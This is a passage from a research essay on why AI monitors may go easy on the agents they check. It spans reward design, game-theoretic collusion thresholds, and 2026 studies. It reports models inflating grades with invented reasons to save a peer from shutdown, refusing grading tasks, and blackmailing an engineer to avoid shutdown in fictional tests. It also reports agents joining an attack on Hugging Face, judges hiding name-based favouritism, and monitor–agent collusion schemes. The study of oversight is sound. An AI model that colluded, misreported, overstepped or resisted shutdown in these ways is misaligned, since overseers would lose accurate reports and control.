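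Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, instead gives both sides the same reward. A worker answers a task, and a critic decides which answers count as the same. The mechanism then runs the worker again on the same task. If the answer is different, both lose 1. If it is the same, the mechanism gives the worker new tasks until the original answer comes up again, and both earn 1 for each new task that got a different answer. Suppose the tasks are to judge whether programs are flawed. A worker that calls every program sound earns nothing, because the first new task gets the same answer. A worker that correctly separates sound programs from flawed ones earns 1 on average if half of them are flawed.

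Robertson proves that no combination of worker and critic can earn more than an honest worker with a suitable critic. This protects against coordination better than peer scoring does, but the reward encourages answers that depend on the task, which are not necessarily true. A worker that called every flawed program clean and every clean program flawed would earn as much as an honest one, because its answers carry the same information.

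### A monitor with an unknown bias

Bergemann and colleagues also consider a monitor that sets the rewards for a stronger agent. Suppose the right action is a number θ between 0 and 1, which the agent can work out and the monitor can't. The agent prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The monitor knows b, perhaps from reading the agent's written reasoning, but has its own bias, w, and would like the agent to choose θ + w.

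If the monitor can only approve the agent or impose a fixed default action, it may have to let a biased agent go ahead. With an agent bias of b = 0.3 and a monitor bias of w = 0.1, the monitor approves, and the company's loss, the squared error, is 0.3² = 0.09. If the monitor can choose the agent's rewards freely, it steers the agent to θ + 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.01. But the monitor would do the same to an unbiased agent, which would have caused no loss if left alone. Giving a biased monitor more control therefore helps when the agent is more biased than the monitor, but can do harm otherwise.

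The company can avoid even this loss without knowing w, if it knows an upper limit on w. It gives the monitor a menu of reward schedules, one for each possible value of b. The schedule for 0.3 deducts 0.6 for every unit the agent raises its action, which cancels a bias of 0.3. The monitor would prefer the schedule for 0.2, because that would leave the agent with a bias of 0.1, the same as the monitor's.

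To prevent this, every schedule also allows two extreme actions, such as 1.8 and −0.8. The company sets the rewards for these actions so that the agent prefers one of them only if the monitor has misstated its bias. If the monitor reports 0.2 when the truth is 0.3, the agent will choose 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.9. The monitor would lose far more from this than it gains from the small shift at other values of θ. Any monitor whose bias is no more than 0.17 in either direction therefore does best by reporting it truthfully, and the agent then chooses θ.

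This result is much closer to ordinary oversight than peer scoring is, but it also assumes that the monitor and the agent act separately. If the agent agreed to hold back from the extreme action, the monitor could safely report 0.2. Both would be better off, because the monitor would get the action it prefers and the agent would face a smaller penalty for an action closer to its own ideal. The agent would be tempted to break the agreement whenever θ was above 0.9. So rewards that can control a monitor and an agent acting separately may still let both gain by cooperating.

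The monitor also needs to know the agent's bias, and reading the agent's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to learn it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

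### When training doesn't produce the intended aim

A reward affects a model's behaviour in the situations that come up during training. Once the model is in use, its behaviour depends on the dispositions it has acquired, which may not match the reward in other situations. The selfish model that Lu and colleagues trained is a small example. In the prisoner's dilemma, the game it had trained on, it never reciprocated the other player's cooperation. In a related game, it could keep all the money another player had invested or return part of it. Keeping all the money always paid more, yet the model returned part of it about 55% of the time.

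Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar gap in the training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Nearly all of the training meant to make these models harmless had consisted of conversations with users. The models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests where they acted on their own, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this behaviour came largely from the gap in training, and not from rewards that had encouraged it.

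Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, in which the model resisted temptation to misbehave. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for resisting, misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misconduct on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

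A different set of examples, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma and had no opportunity to misbehave itself, achieved the same improvement on the tests with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also had the best overall score on the audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Neither the documents nor the stories were designed around the blackmail test.

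The results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest how training a monitor against collusion might fail, though they did not study monitors. A developer could plant flaws in an agent's code and reward the monitor for reporting them. The monitor might then do very well on planted flaws but remain lenient in situations that look different. The developer would also lose a useful test, because a good score would no longer be strong evidence of how the monitor behaves elsewhere. Teaching the monitor why its reports matter might work better, since explaining the reasons for good behaviour helped with Claude.

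Seven months after that study, Lindsey still wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In the most encouraging result for oversight, Luo and colleagues used training to almost eliminate collusion, even on new tasks. However, those tasks kept the same rules and the same two roles, which is a much smaller change than moving from conversation to independent action, where the training of the Claude 4 models fell short.

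## Can a monitor favour an agent when nothing rewards it for doing so?

Luo and colleagues' new rewards worked because the old ones had caused the collusion, just as profit makes sellers collude. But a monitor can let bad work through without gaining from it. It may be lenient for other reasons, as the models that So and Imas tested favoured a chief executive who gave them nothing in return. Or it may make a correlated error, approving a flawed answer because it would have given the same one. Neither failure requires the monitor and agent to gain together, so a principal can't rule them out just by getting the rewards right.

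### Grading an agent that faces shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether a model will protect another AI system when nobody has asked it to. The study used eight models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and the open-weight Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. In the scenarios closest to oversight, the model works for a fictional company called OpenBrain and has to grade a second AI agent, its "peer". Company policy is to shut down the peer if it gets a low grade, and its record is bad enough that an honest grade would be low. The study also covered more direct ways of resisting a shutdown.

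A follow-up by the same team, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the grading tasks in detail. In one, the model reads 12 months of the peer's revenue and costs and grades it A, B or C. The correct grade for these figures is C, which triggers the shutdown. In another, the model marks 20 of the peer's answers to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and the peer needs an average of 80% to avoid shutdown. Other versions replace these answers with word associations, which the model marks for creativity, or with mock "harmful" outputs.

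Before grading, the model reads a summary of its 47 past rounds with the peer in games about trust and sharing. The summary has three versions, which give the peer a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 (good), 5.2 (neutral) or 2.1 (bad). In the prisoner's dilemma, 14 of 15 rounds with the good peer ended in mutual cooperation, compared with 2 of 15 with the bad peer. Potter and colleagues chose games unrelated to grading so that the model would have less reason to think the peer mattered to its present or future tasks. This makes it harder to explain any inflated grades as an investment in future favours.

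A high grade alone doesn't show that the model was protecting the peer, since it might be a generous marker or bad at arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran each grading task again with no mention of a shutdown, and subtracted one rate from the other:

inflation = share of runs with a passing grade when failure means shutdown − share with a passing grade when it doesn't

Suppose a model passes the peer in 30 of 50 runs when a shutdown is at stake, and in 10 of 50 when it isn't. Its inflation is then 60% − 20% = 40 percentage points. If the model were only misjudging the answers, it would do so in both versions, and its inflation would be about zero. Comparing the two versions therefore gives much better evidence of leniency than counting undeserved grades would.

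All eight models protected the peer in at least some scenarios. They protected even the bad peer, but did so more often for peers with a better record. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) describes GPT 5.2's misrepresentation as consistent but moderate. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, *Fortune*). The rates of up to 99% in the study's abstract shouldn't be read as rates of inflated grades. Kahn reports 99.7% for one of the more direct forms of resistance.

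Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly, arguing that the peer deserved an appeals process. This is also a failure of oversight, because the company doesn't get its grade. But the company knows the grade is missing, whereas an inflated grade looks like any other. Dietrich adds that an open refusal lets the operator reconsider the instruction and revise it if necessary.

### What a replication found

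Later in 2026, a separate team repeated the experiment with five of the eight models, leaving out Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 4.7. They ran each combination of model, scenario and working history 50 times, and examined only behaviours for which the original study had found a statistically significant effect. In most scenarios, the models again gave more protection to peers with a better record.

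The replication confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged setup, their results also differed from those they had published. Google may have changed the model without changing its name. A company that wants to know how lenient its monitor is would have to measure this itself, and repeat the measurement from time to time.

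The most informative test in the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee, who would be fired after a low score, and kept the working history and the rest of the setup the same. Across the four models tested, protection for the human and for the AI did not differ significantly. The models had understood the change, since an automated check of their reports found that they treated the employee as a person in at least 99.8% of runs.

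If the models had inflated grades out of loyalty to other AI systems, they should have helped the human less. The result fits better with a general reluctance to seriously harm someone the model has a history with. The original researchers had listed something like this among their possible explanations. Kahn reports that these included an overgeneralised idea of harm from safety training, role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training text, and perhaps a genuine motive to preserve the peer. Only the last is at all like loyalty, and it need not be loyalty to AIs in particular.

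The experiment could have missed a modest preference for AI peers, because with only 50 runs on each side of a comparison, chance alone can produce a difference of almost 20 points. Still, the results make a large preference unlikely in these models. This is only partly reassuring for a principal. It counts against AI systems siding with one another against people, but it also means that a monitor can shield an agent without seeing it as one of its own kind.

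The replication also tested whether model size, reasoning length and training stage affected how much models protected their peers. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, smaller models tended to protect their peers more, though not at every step in size. This could matter to a company that uses a small model as its monitor to save money. Longer reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the combined rate for all the behaviours hardly changed over three successive stages of training (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%), although the mix of behaviours did. This result comes from one small model, but it is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training can work in one situation and not in another.

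### How realistic are the scenarios?

A working monitor wouldn't normally read a report on 47 trust games with the agent it is checking, followed by a policy that makes the agent's survival depend on one score. Details like these could suggest to a model that it is in a story about loyalty between machines and should play its part. *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, a commentary on the study, relays this criticism from an Axios report and quotes Yujin Potter's reply that her team had never argued that the models have a genuine motive to protect their peers. Her reply doesn't address whether models that were playing a part would also play it in real monitoring work. The replication can't settle this either, because it used the same scenarios.

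The wording of the prompts may matter too. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research in which models almost stopped resisting their *own* shutdown once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The prompts did end with general encouragement to take the initiative. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* reproduces this ending, which tells the model to develop a plan and keep working until nothing is left to do, and says that it needs no permission to complete an assigned task. The follow-up also tested the scenarios without this ending, and with the names of real AI companies.

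The same team moved some of the non-grading scenarios into commercial agent software with working servers. In 16 runs, agents still discovered that an important file was a dummy, but the researchers saw no major change in the agents' behaviour.

One case outside the laboratory suggests that agents can help each other to their own disadvantage. The research organisation METR investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) summarises METR's findings, reporting that agents joined the attack out of "a general inclination to help their peers" and that some gave up their own task scores to test techniques that would benefit the others. None of these agents had the job of monitoring another. The paper also notes that the agents may have thought of the whole group as themselves, and that some commentators blame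 training in which many agents learned together. If that training rewarded the agents for helping each other, they were acting on a habit that had been rewarded earlier, even though nothing rewarded it during the attack.

The grading experiments are therefore good evidence that a monitor can inflate an agent's grade without being rewarded for it, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often this would happen in ordinary use.

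### Does it matter who the agent is?

In Potter's standard scenarios, a model always grades a peer with its own name (a Gemini model grades "Gemini Agent 2"), so the results can't show whether a shared name makes a difference. Cassel and colleagues tested this directly, though mostly in situations that don't involve monitoring. They measured behaviour in five models that looks like *welfare regard*, their term for a disposition to consider how one's actions may benefit or harm others for their own sake.

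In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 could give some of its resources to another agent. The experiment independently varied which model the other agent was and which name Claude saw for it. Claude gave resources 51% of the time when the agent was GPT-5.5 under the name Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time when it was Opus 4.8 under the name GPT-5.5. The name had a clear effect and the actual model had no detectable effect, even though the two models behaved differently (GPT-5.5 made fewer requests, for example).

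Claude rated both models' abilities at about 75 out of 100, so perceived ability doesn't explain its preference. Claude also didn't reveal the preference in its explanations. It usually said that sharing was efficient when the other agent had a Claude name, and that it had to focus on its own task when the agent had a different name. A principal who asked such a model why it had treated two agents differently would get a sensible answer that left out the cause.

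The evidence that a Claude monitor would go easy on a Claude agent is much weaker. Cassel and colleagues included one monitoring task, in which a model reviews a conversation where one agent is abusing another and can step in. Claude at first seemed to intervene more readily to protect agents from its own family, but that difference did not replicate. Protecting an agent from abuse also differs from hiding its misconduct. The researchers write that nobody has yet established a link between welfare regard and collusion in current models.

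Not all models favour their own family either. Gemini 3.1 Pro did, mainly in two of the seven settings, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse than it treated models from other families. A model's role may matter as much as the name it sees. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted an agent that was having a hard time in 43% of cases when they were its manager, but in only 14% when they were its equal. Comforting an agent does little harm to the principal. But if responsibility for an agent makes a model more protective of it, giving a monitor authority over the agent it checks could bias the monitor in the agent's favour.

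Dietrich proposes hiding model names to reduce favouritism in TRUST, a system in which three AI models assess the same political statement and a fourth, the supervisor, combines their assessments. The supervisor currently sees which model wrote each assessment. Dietrich would remove the names but keep the roles, arguing that short texts written to a strict role reveal little about their author. He has not tested this. Cassel's results suggest that hiding names could reduce favouritism that depends on a name. It would do less to reduce the leniency in Potter's scenarios, where the monitor would still see the working history and the threat of shutdown, and it would not prevent mistakes that the monitor and the agent share.

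### When the judge would have made the same mistake

Correlated error is easier to study than leniency because researchers can measure how alike two models are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a measure. It has to account for accuracy, since two good models will agree on most questions merely because both are usually right.

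Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of questions right, and every question has five options. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions. Both will be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and in a quarter of those cases they will happen to pick the same wrong option, which adds 1%. So they would agree on 65% of the questions by chance. Goel and colleagues' measure, called CAPA, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

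κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 79% of the questions, κ is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.4. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often. CAPA counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, whereas an older measure counted any two wrong answers as agreement.

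CAPA also accounts for how confident the models are. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and the other gives them 51% and 49%, their agreement on that question is about 0.5. A measure based only on their first choices would record complete disagreement.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They put 8,707 difficult questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once as free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine language models then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong, using only their own knowledge.

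All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because weak models tend to be unlike strong judges and also deserve lower marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and was still statistically significant for all nine. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

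Goel and colleagues call this *affinity bias*, after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. Despite the name, a judge with no preferences would produce the same pattern if it marked an answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself. Suppose the judge and the model it marks are both right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge passes 65% of the model's answers. If their similarity is 0.4, it passes 79%, although the model is no more accurate.

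What matters for oversight is how many wrong answers the judge passes. When mistakes are unrelated, the judge passes 1 of the 20 wrong answers the model gives per 100 questions, or 5%. For the similar pair, suppose the 79 matching answers consist of 72 that are right and 7 that are wrong. The judge then passes 7 of the 20 wrong answers, or 35%. It catches 13 mistakes instead of 19, though it is no less capable or honest.

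These judges and models date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. That may help less than one would hope, because Goel and colleagues found that, among the models they compared, more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this has continued, a modern monitor will catch many errors that an older one would have missed, but a larger proportion of the errors it still misses will be ones it shares with the agent.

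### Models that judge their own work

A monitor and an agent are most similar when a model judges its own output. In one of several studies that Cassel and colleagues review, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models can favour their own texts over those of other models. A model may also give its own work a high mark because the work is better. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) allowed for this by comparing the judges' marks with those of human experts, and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves and other models from their own families.

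The comparison with experts shows that the marks were too high, but not why. The model may have recognised its own style and preferred it, or it may have missed mistakes that it tends to make itself. Experiments with false labels help to separate these explanations. The judge marks the same text under different names, so the mistakes stay the same and only favouritism can account for a difference in marks. Saraf and colleagues (2025) found that the name influenced the marks and strengthened Claude's preference for its own work. Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed the influence of labels, and found that models often don't mention it in their reasoning. Claude models also favoured Anthropic, the company that makes them.

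Self-preference comes partly from the name attached to the work and probably also from mistakes that the judge and the author share. A false or missing label can remove the effect of the name, but the effect of shared mistakes remains for as long as the judge and the author reason alike.

### How to tell the causes apart

Suppose a company plants flaws in its coding agent's work and finds that the monitor reports too few of them. The monitor may be colluding for a reward, being lenient without being rewarded for it, or making the same mistakes as the agent. The company can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time. It can stop rewarding approval, hide or alter what the monitor knows about the agent (for example, its name, its record and what will happen to it), or put a different model behind the same name and record. The table shows how the number of missed flaws should change in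 each case.

| Cause | Approval no longer rewarded | Monitor knows something different about the agent | Different model, same name and record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion for a reward | Fewer missed | Little change, unless the monitor rewards a particular partner | Little change, unless the two had worked out an arrangement |
| Leniency without a reward | Little change | Fewer missed | Little change |
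| Correlated error | Little change | Little change | Fewer missed |

Several of the experiments already correspond to one column of this table. When Dash and colleagues stopped training a judge on its own approvals, its usefulness no longer collapsed, which suggests that the reward caused the collapse. Potter and colleagues changed the working history and the threat of shutdown, and the grades changed too. Cassel and colleagues changed the name and the model separately, which is the cleanest design, but they tested resource sharing rather than monitoring. Goel and colleagues compared hundreds of pairs of models but changed nothing else, so although their results fit correlated error well, they don't rule out some favouritism.

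The first change needs the most care. If the monitor learned to approve bad work during training, it may go on doing so after the reward stops, so the company should compare it with a monitor that never had the reward. The company should also remove the reward for approval, not just add a larger one for catching flaws, because even behaviour that nothing rewards can become less common when it has a downside. In Cassel's monitoring task, Claude always stepped in to protect the abused agent when fewer than three other conversations would go unreviewed as a result. As that number rose towards 200, Claude stepped in less and less often in three of the six conversations, though the number made no difference in the other three. A big enough reward for accuracy might suppress leniency in the same way, and the company would wrongly conclude that a reward had caused the leniency.

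If the company changes the agent's model, the new agent will write different code, with different flaws that may be easier to spot. The company should plant the same flaws in both agents' work where it can, and otherwise have people check that the flaws are equally hard to find. It should also keep the same monitor, because a new one could be stricter or more skilful for reasons unrelated to the agent.

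If none of the three changes makes a difference, the monitor may not be very good at finding flaws, or it may be lenient with every agent. Testing it on anonymous work by several unrelated agents, with nothing at stake, would show how it performs in general.

The causes can also occur together. Suppose the monitor misses 40% of the planted flaws, and the company tries three changes separately. The miss rate falls to 35% without the reward, to 30% without the name and record, and to 15% with a different model behind the agent. Correlated error would then be the largest cause, but not the only one. To see how the causes combine, the company would have to test all eight combinations of the three changes. With 50 runs of each combination, it could compare 200 runs with a given change to 200 without it, and a difference of more than about 10 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

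## Does repeated interaction work the same way in both settings?

A monitor can miss a flaw or grade an agent too kindly the first time they meet, but neither can punish the other unless they meet again. The sellers in the pricing experiments faced the same rival for at least hundreds of rounds, and a monitor may well review the same agent just as often. But a cartel also depends on how much each side would gain by breaking the arrangement and how much it would lose afterwards, and these amounts differ for a monitor and an agent.

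### How repetition can sustain a high price

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, gives two conditions for retaliation to deter firms from undercutting each other. A firm that undercuts must lose more from the retaliation than it gained by undercutting, and the other firms must find it in their interest to retaliate when the time comes.

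The simplest retaliation is to charge the competitive price forever after. For the two sellers in the earlier example, who earned 15 each by colluding and 10 each by competing, this gave a threshold of 0.5 when undercutting earned 20. Suppose undercutting earns 22 instead. With a discount factor of δ, a seller that keeps to the high price earns 15 + 15δ + 15δ² + …, which adds up to 15 / (1 − δ). A seller that undercuts earns 22 now and 10 in every later round. It therefore keeps to the high price if

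15 / (1 − δ) ≥ 22 + 10δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 15 ≥ 22 − 12δ, so δ must be at least (22 − 15) / (22 − 10), or about 0.58. Sellers must be more patient when the temptation to undercut is stronger. The second condition holds automatically here, because neither seller could gain by raising its price alone.

The discount factor can also represent the chance that the interaction continues. If sellers value all rounds equally, but each round has a probability δ of being followed by another, the sums are the same. A threshold of 0.5 then means that the sellers must expect at least two rounds on average, counting the current one.

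For a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, Ivaldi and colleagues calculate a threshold of 0.5 with two firms and 0.67 with three. The two-firm threshold rises to 0.84 if the firms compete only in every fourth period, because retaliation comes later. Collusion is also harder when firms can't see each other's prices, because a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether a rival cheated or demand collapsed. To deter cheating, the firms must start a price war in either case. If demand collapses more than half the time, they can't sustain collusion however patient they are.

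A threshold shows when collusion is possible, but not whether it will happen. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to a one-round equilibrium. But never cooperating is also an equilibrium, and Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory doesn't predict which equilibrium an industry will reach.

### The same calculation for a monitor and an agent

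In the one-round equilibrium of Agarwal and colleagues' auditing game, the agent earned 10 on average and the monitor earned 0. Both did better if the agent always misbehaved and the monitor audited 10% of the time. This arrangement has a weakness when the game repeats, because an agent that fails an audit can't tell whether the audit was one of the agreed 10% or a breach.

A signal that both can see would solve this problem. Agarwal and colleagues analyse only a single round, so the following example is made up. Suppose each task has a random number, and the monitor audits only tasks whose number ends in 0. The agent misbehaves in every round, even when it knows it will be caught. In audited rounds, the monitor catches it, and the agent earns 2 and the monitor 4. In all other rounds, the monitor stays silent, and they earn 12 and 0. On average, the agent earns 11 a round and the monitor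 0.4, as before, which is 1 and 0.4 more than they earn in the one-round equilibrium.

Suppose that after any breach, both go back to the one-round equilibrium for good. The monitor's temptation comes in the rounds when it should stay silent. By auditing, it would earn 4 at once and lose 0.4 in every later round. It stays silent if

0.4δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 4, so δ ≥ 10/11, or about 0.91.

The agent's temptation comes in the rounds when it should let itself be caught. By behaving well instead, it would earn 10 rather than 2, and lose 1 in every later round. It keeps to the arrangement if

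δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 8, so δ ≥ 8/9, or about 0.89.

If the agent lets itself be caught less often, the arrangement becomes easier for the agent to sustain but harder for the monitor. When it is caught one round in twenty, the agent needs only a 0.84 probability of another round, but the monitor needs 0.95. The best compromise is one round in nine, when both need 0.90. The pair must then expect ten rounds on average, compared with two for the sellers.

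The agent also gives up more than the monitor gains from its gift, a loss the sellers avoid because they don't need such gifts. Each time the monitor catches the agent, the agent gives up 10 (it earns 2 instead of 12) and the monitor receives only 4. In terms of the supervisor model, the agent gives up 2.5 for every 1 the monitor receives, so c is 1.5.

The monitor and the agent also can't make up for this with harsher threats. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that a price war can push profits below the competitive level for a while, which lets firms sustain higher prices than they otherwise could. In the auditing game, the agent can always earn 10 by behaving, and the monitor can always get 0 by never auditing. These are also their payoffs in the one-round equilibrium, so neither can threaten the other with anything worse.

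Even the threat of returning to that equilibrium is uncertain for models in training because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, the equilibrium is not in general a stable point where behaviour settles. The threat also works only if training makes later rounds count. If training scores each review separately, δ is effectively zero, and the monitor learns to take the 4 immediately.

Where later rounds do count, ten rounds isn't many, since a coding agent could submit ten changes to the same monitor in a day. It is harder for both sides to arrive at the same signal and understand it the same way. Two sellers can reach a high price by gradually raising their own prices, but there is no equally obvious way for an agent and a monitor to reach an arrangement where the agent deliberately gets caught in one round out of ten.

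### Unequal partners

The sellers have the same options and face the same temptation, so one threshold describes both. With unequal roles, the threshold may depend on only one side. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) analyzes several such games. In one, a seller can deliver good or bad products, and the buyer permanently stops buying after a bad one. Only the seller is tempted to cheat, since it can earn 4 once instead of 3 every round, and a discount factor of at least 0.25 is enough to keep it delivering good products. In another, a helper has to withhold help as a punishment. It earns 1 a round by withholding help, while helping would earn it 2 once and nothing afterwards, so the threshold is 0.5 and applies to the side that punishes.

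The timing also differs, because sellers set their prices simultaneously, whereas a monitor usually decides what to report after the agent has finished its work. The agent therefore has to misbehave first and trust the monitor not to report it. If the monitor does report it, the agent can punish the monitor only on a later task, and only by behaving better, which deprives the monitor of what it gained from the misbehavior. The monitor punishes the agent by auditing more. Both punishments benefit the principal, much as a price war benefits customers.

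To punish a monitor, the agent also has to know that the monitor reported it. A seller in most of the pricing experiments sees its rival's price in the next round. A monitor's report goes to the principal, who may not tell the agent. If the agent finds out about a report with probability ρ, the formula in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* gives a threshold for the monitor of

δ ≥ 4 / (4 + 0.4ρ).

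If the agent learns of one report in five, this is 0.98, so the monitor would have to expect about 50 rounds. During training, an agent may be able to infer a report from its own lower reward. Once the agent is in use, it may never find out about a report.

One monitor may review many agents. If it reviews ten in turn, it interacts with each one only every tenth round. By Ivaldi and colleagues' reasoning about infrequent competition, this raises its threshold from 0.91 to 0.99 per round. This assumes each agent sees only how the monitor treats it. If the agents could also see how the monitor treated the others, all of them could withhold their gifts after a single breach.

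De Chiara and Schwarz analyse the opposite case, in which one long-lived firm deals with a series of regulators who each handle one decision. Those regulators have no future dealings with the firm to protect, so only the firm needs to be patient. With the numbers used for the paper's graph, capture becomes possible once the firm's discount factor reaches about 0.23. This depends on the firm's hiring being visible. A promise to pay a secret bribe *after* a favourable report fails however patient the firm is, because later regulators couldn't see whether the firm had kept it.

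*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999), by contrast, models a regulator and a firm that are both long-lived. Capture grows out of their repeated dealings, and the outcome depends on the patience of everyone involved, including the politicians in charge.

A monitor that starts every review with no memory is like De Chiara and Schwarz's short-lived regulator. The monitor can't wait for a reward, but it could in principle respond to a visible record showing that the agent repays leniency. The agent would have to leave that record somewhere the monitor reads, such as the code or the log, and the principal can read it there too.

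The company mostly decides whether a monitor has a memory. A pricing agent needs past prices and sales to do its job, but a monitor can often judge a piece of code without knowing about its earlier dealings with the agent that wrote it. If neither side remembers those dealings, neither can reward or punish the other for them.

### Do language models respond to the future?

All these thresholds assume players who weigh a gain now against losses later. Tewolde and colleagues tested how language models play four *social dilemmas*, games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. They used six models, most of them recent, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told them to maximise their own points. They scored the results from 0, where nobody cooperates, to 1, where everyone does.

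| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round | 0.07 |
| Repeated with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Partner changes each round, models see its recent record | 0.32 |
| Partner changes each round, models also see the records of its past partners | 0.23 |

Repetition clearly affects how these models behave. But cooperation hardly changed when Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of a further round in the prisoner's dilemma between 0.7 and 0.9. This is consistent with the theory, because every value they tried was above the threshold for sustaining cooperation. That threshold is 0.5 in their version, where mutual cooperation earns each player 2, exploiting a cooperator earns 3 and mutual defection earns each player 1.

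*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested a much wider range of discount factors (0.1, 0.5 and 0.99) in a game where one player can give up some of its own payoff to help another. It reports that most models helped more often as the discount factor rose, especially models built for reasoning. Both results fit the pricing experiments, where only extreme differences in patience had a clear effect. There is no evidence that a language model would behave differently at 0.89 than at 0.91, so the thresholds for the monitor and the agent are more useful for judging how hard each arrangement is to sustain than for predicting exactly when it would fail.

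The drop when partners change is more relevant to a monitor that serves many agents. When partners changed, the models cooperated less with an agent that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. An agent that had been generous to one monitor therefore could not count on better treatment from another, at least not from these models.

### Two agents that check each other

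Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on how long collusion lasts between language models that judge each other's work. Human peer review is a useful comparison. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models two strangers at the same conference who could each ask to review the other's paper and then praise it. When they write the reviews, each does better by being honest, whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to ask for the other's paper or even to make contact. The paper concludes that strangers can collude only if someone who fails to return the favour would be worse off later.

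Cahyono's agents also judge each other, but their incentives are different. They play a game designed by Shi and two co-authors, in which an agent may accept the other's work only if it has the complete log, and the logs are too long to send. In Cahyono's version, the agents check whether a Python function meets its specification. A log runs from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, and each agent can send only two messages of up to 200 characters.

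Each correct verdict earns 10 points each for the agent that gives it and the agent whose work it concerns. Suppose each agent's work is correct 87% of the time. The table shows an agent's average points under the normal rules and with a penalty Cahyono tested, which deducts 10 points for each acceptance without the log.

| This agent's verdict | Other accepts | Other rejects | Other accepts, with penalty | Other rejects, with penalty |
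|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 17.4 | 10 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Reject | 10 | 2.6 | 10 | 2.6 |

Under the normal rules, each agent earns more by accepting, whatever the other does. Neither needs an agreement, a threat or trust to do so, so mutual acceptance alone doesn't show that they are cooperating. The penalty makes the game like the one the two sellers face. Each agent does better by rejecting, but both do better if both accept than if both reject. Two agents who cared only about points could then sustain mutual acceptance by threatening to stop accepting, provided their discount factor was at least (10 − 7.4) / (10 − 2.6), or about 0.35.

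### What happened when Cahyono changed one thing at a time

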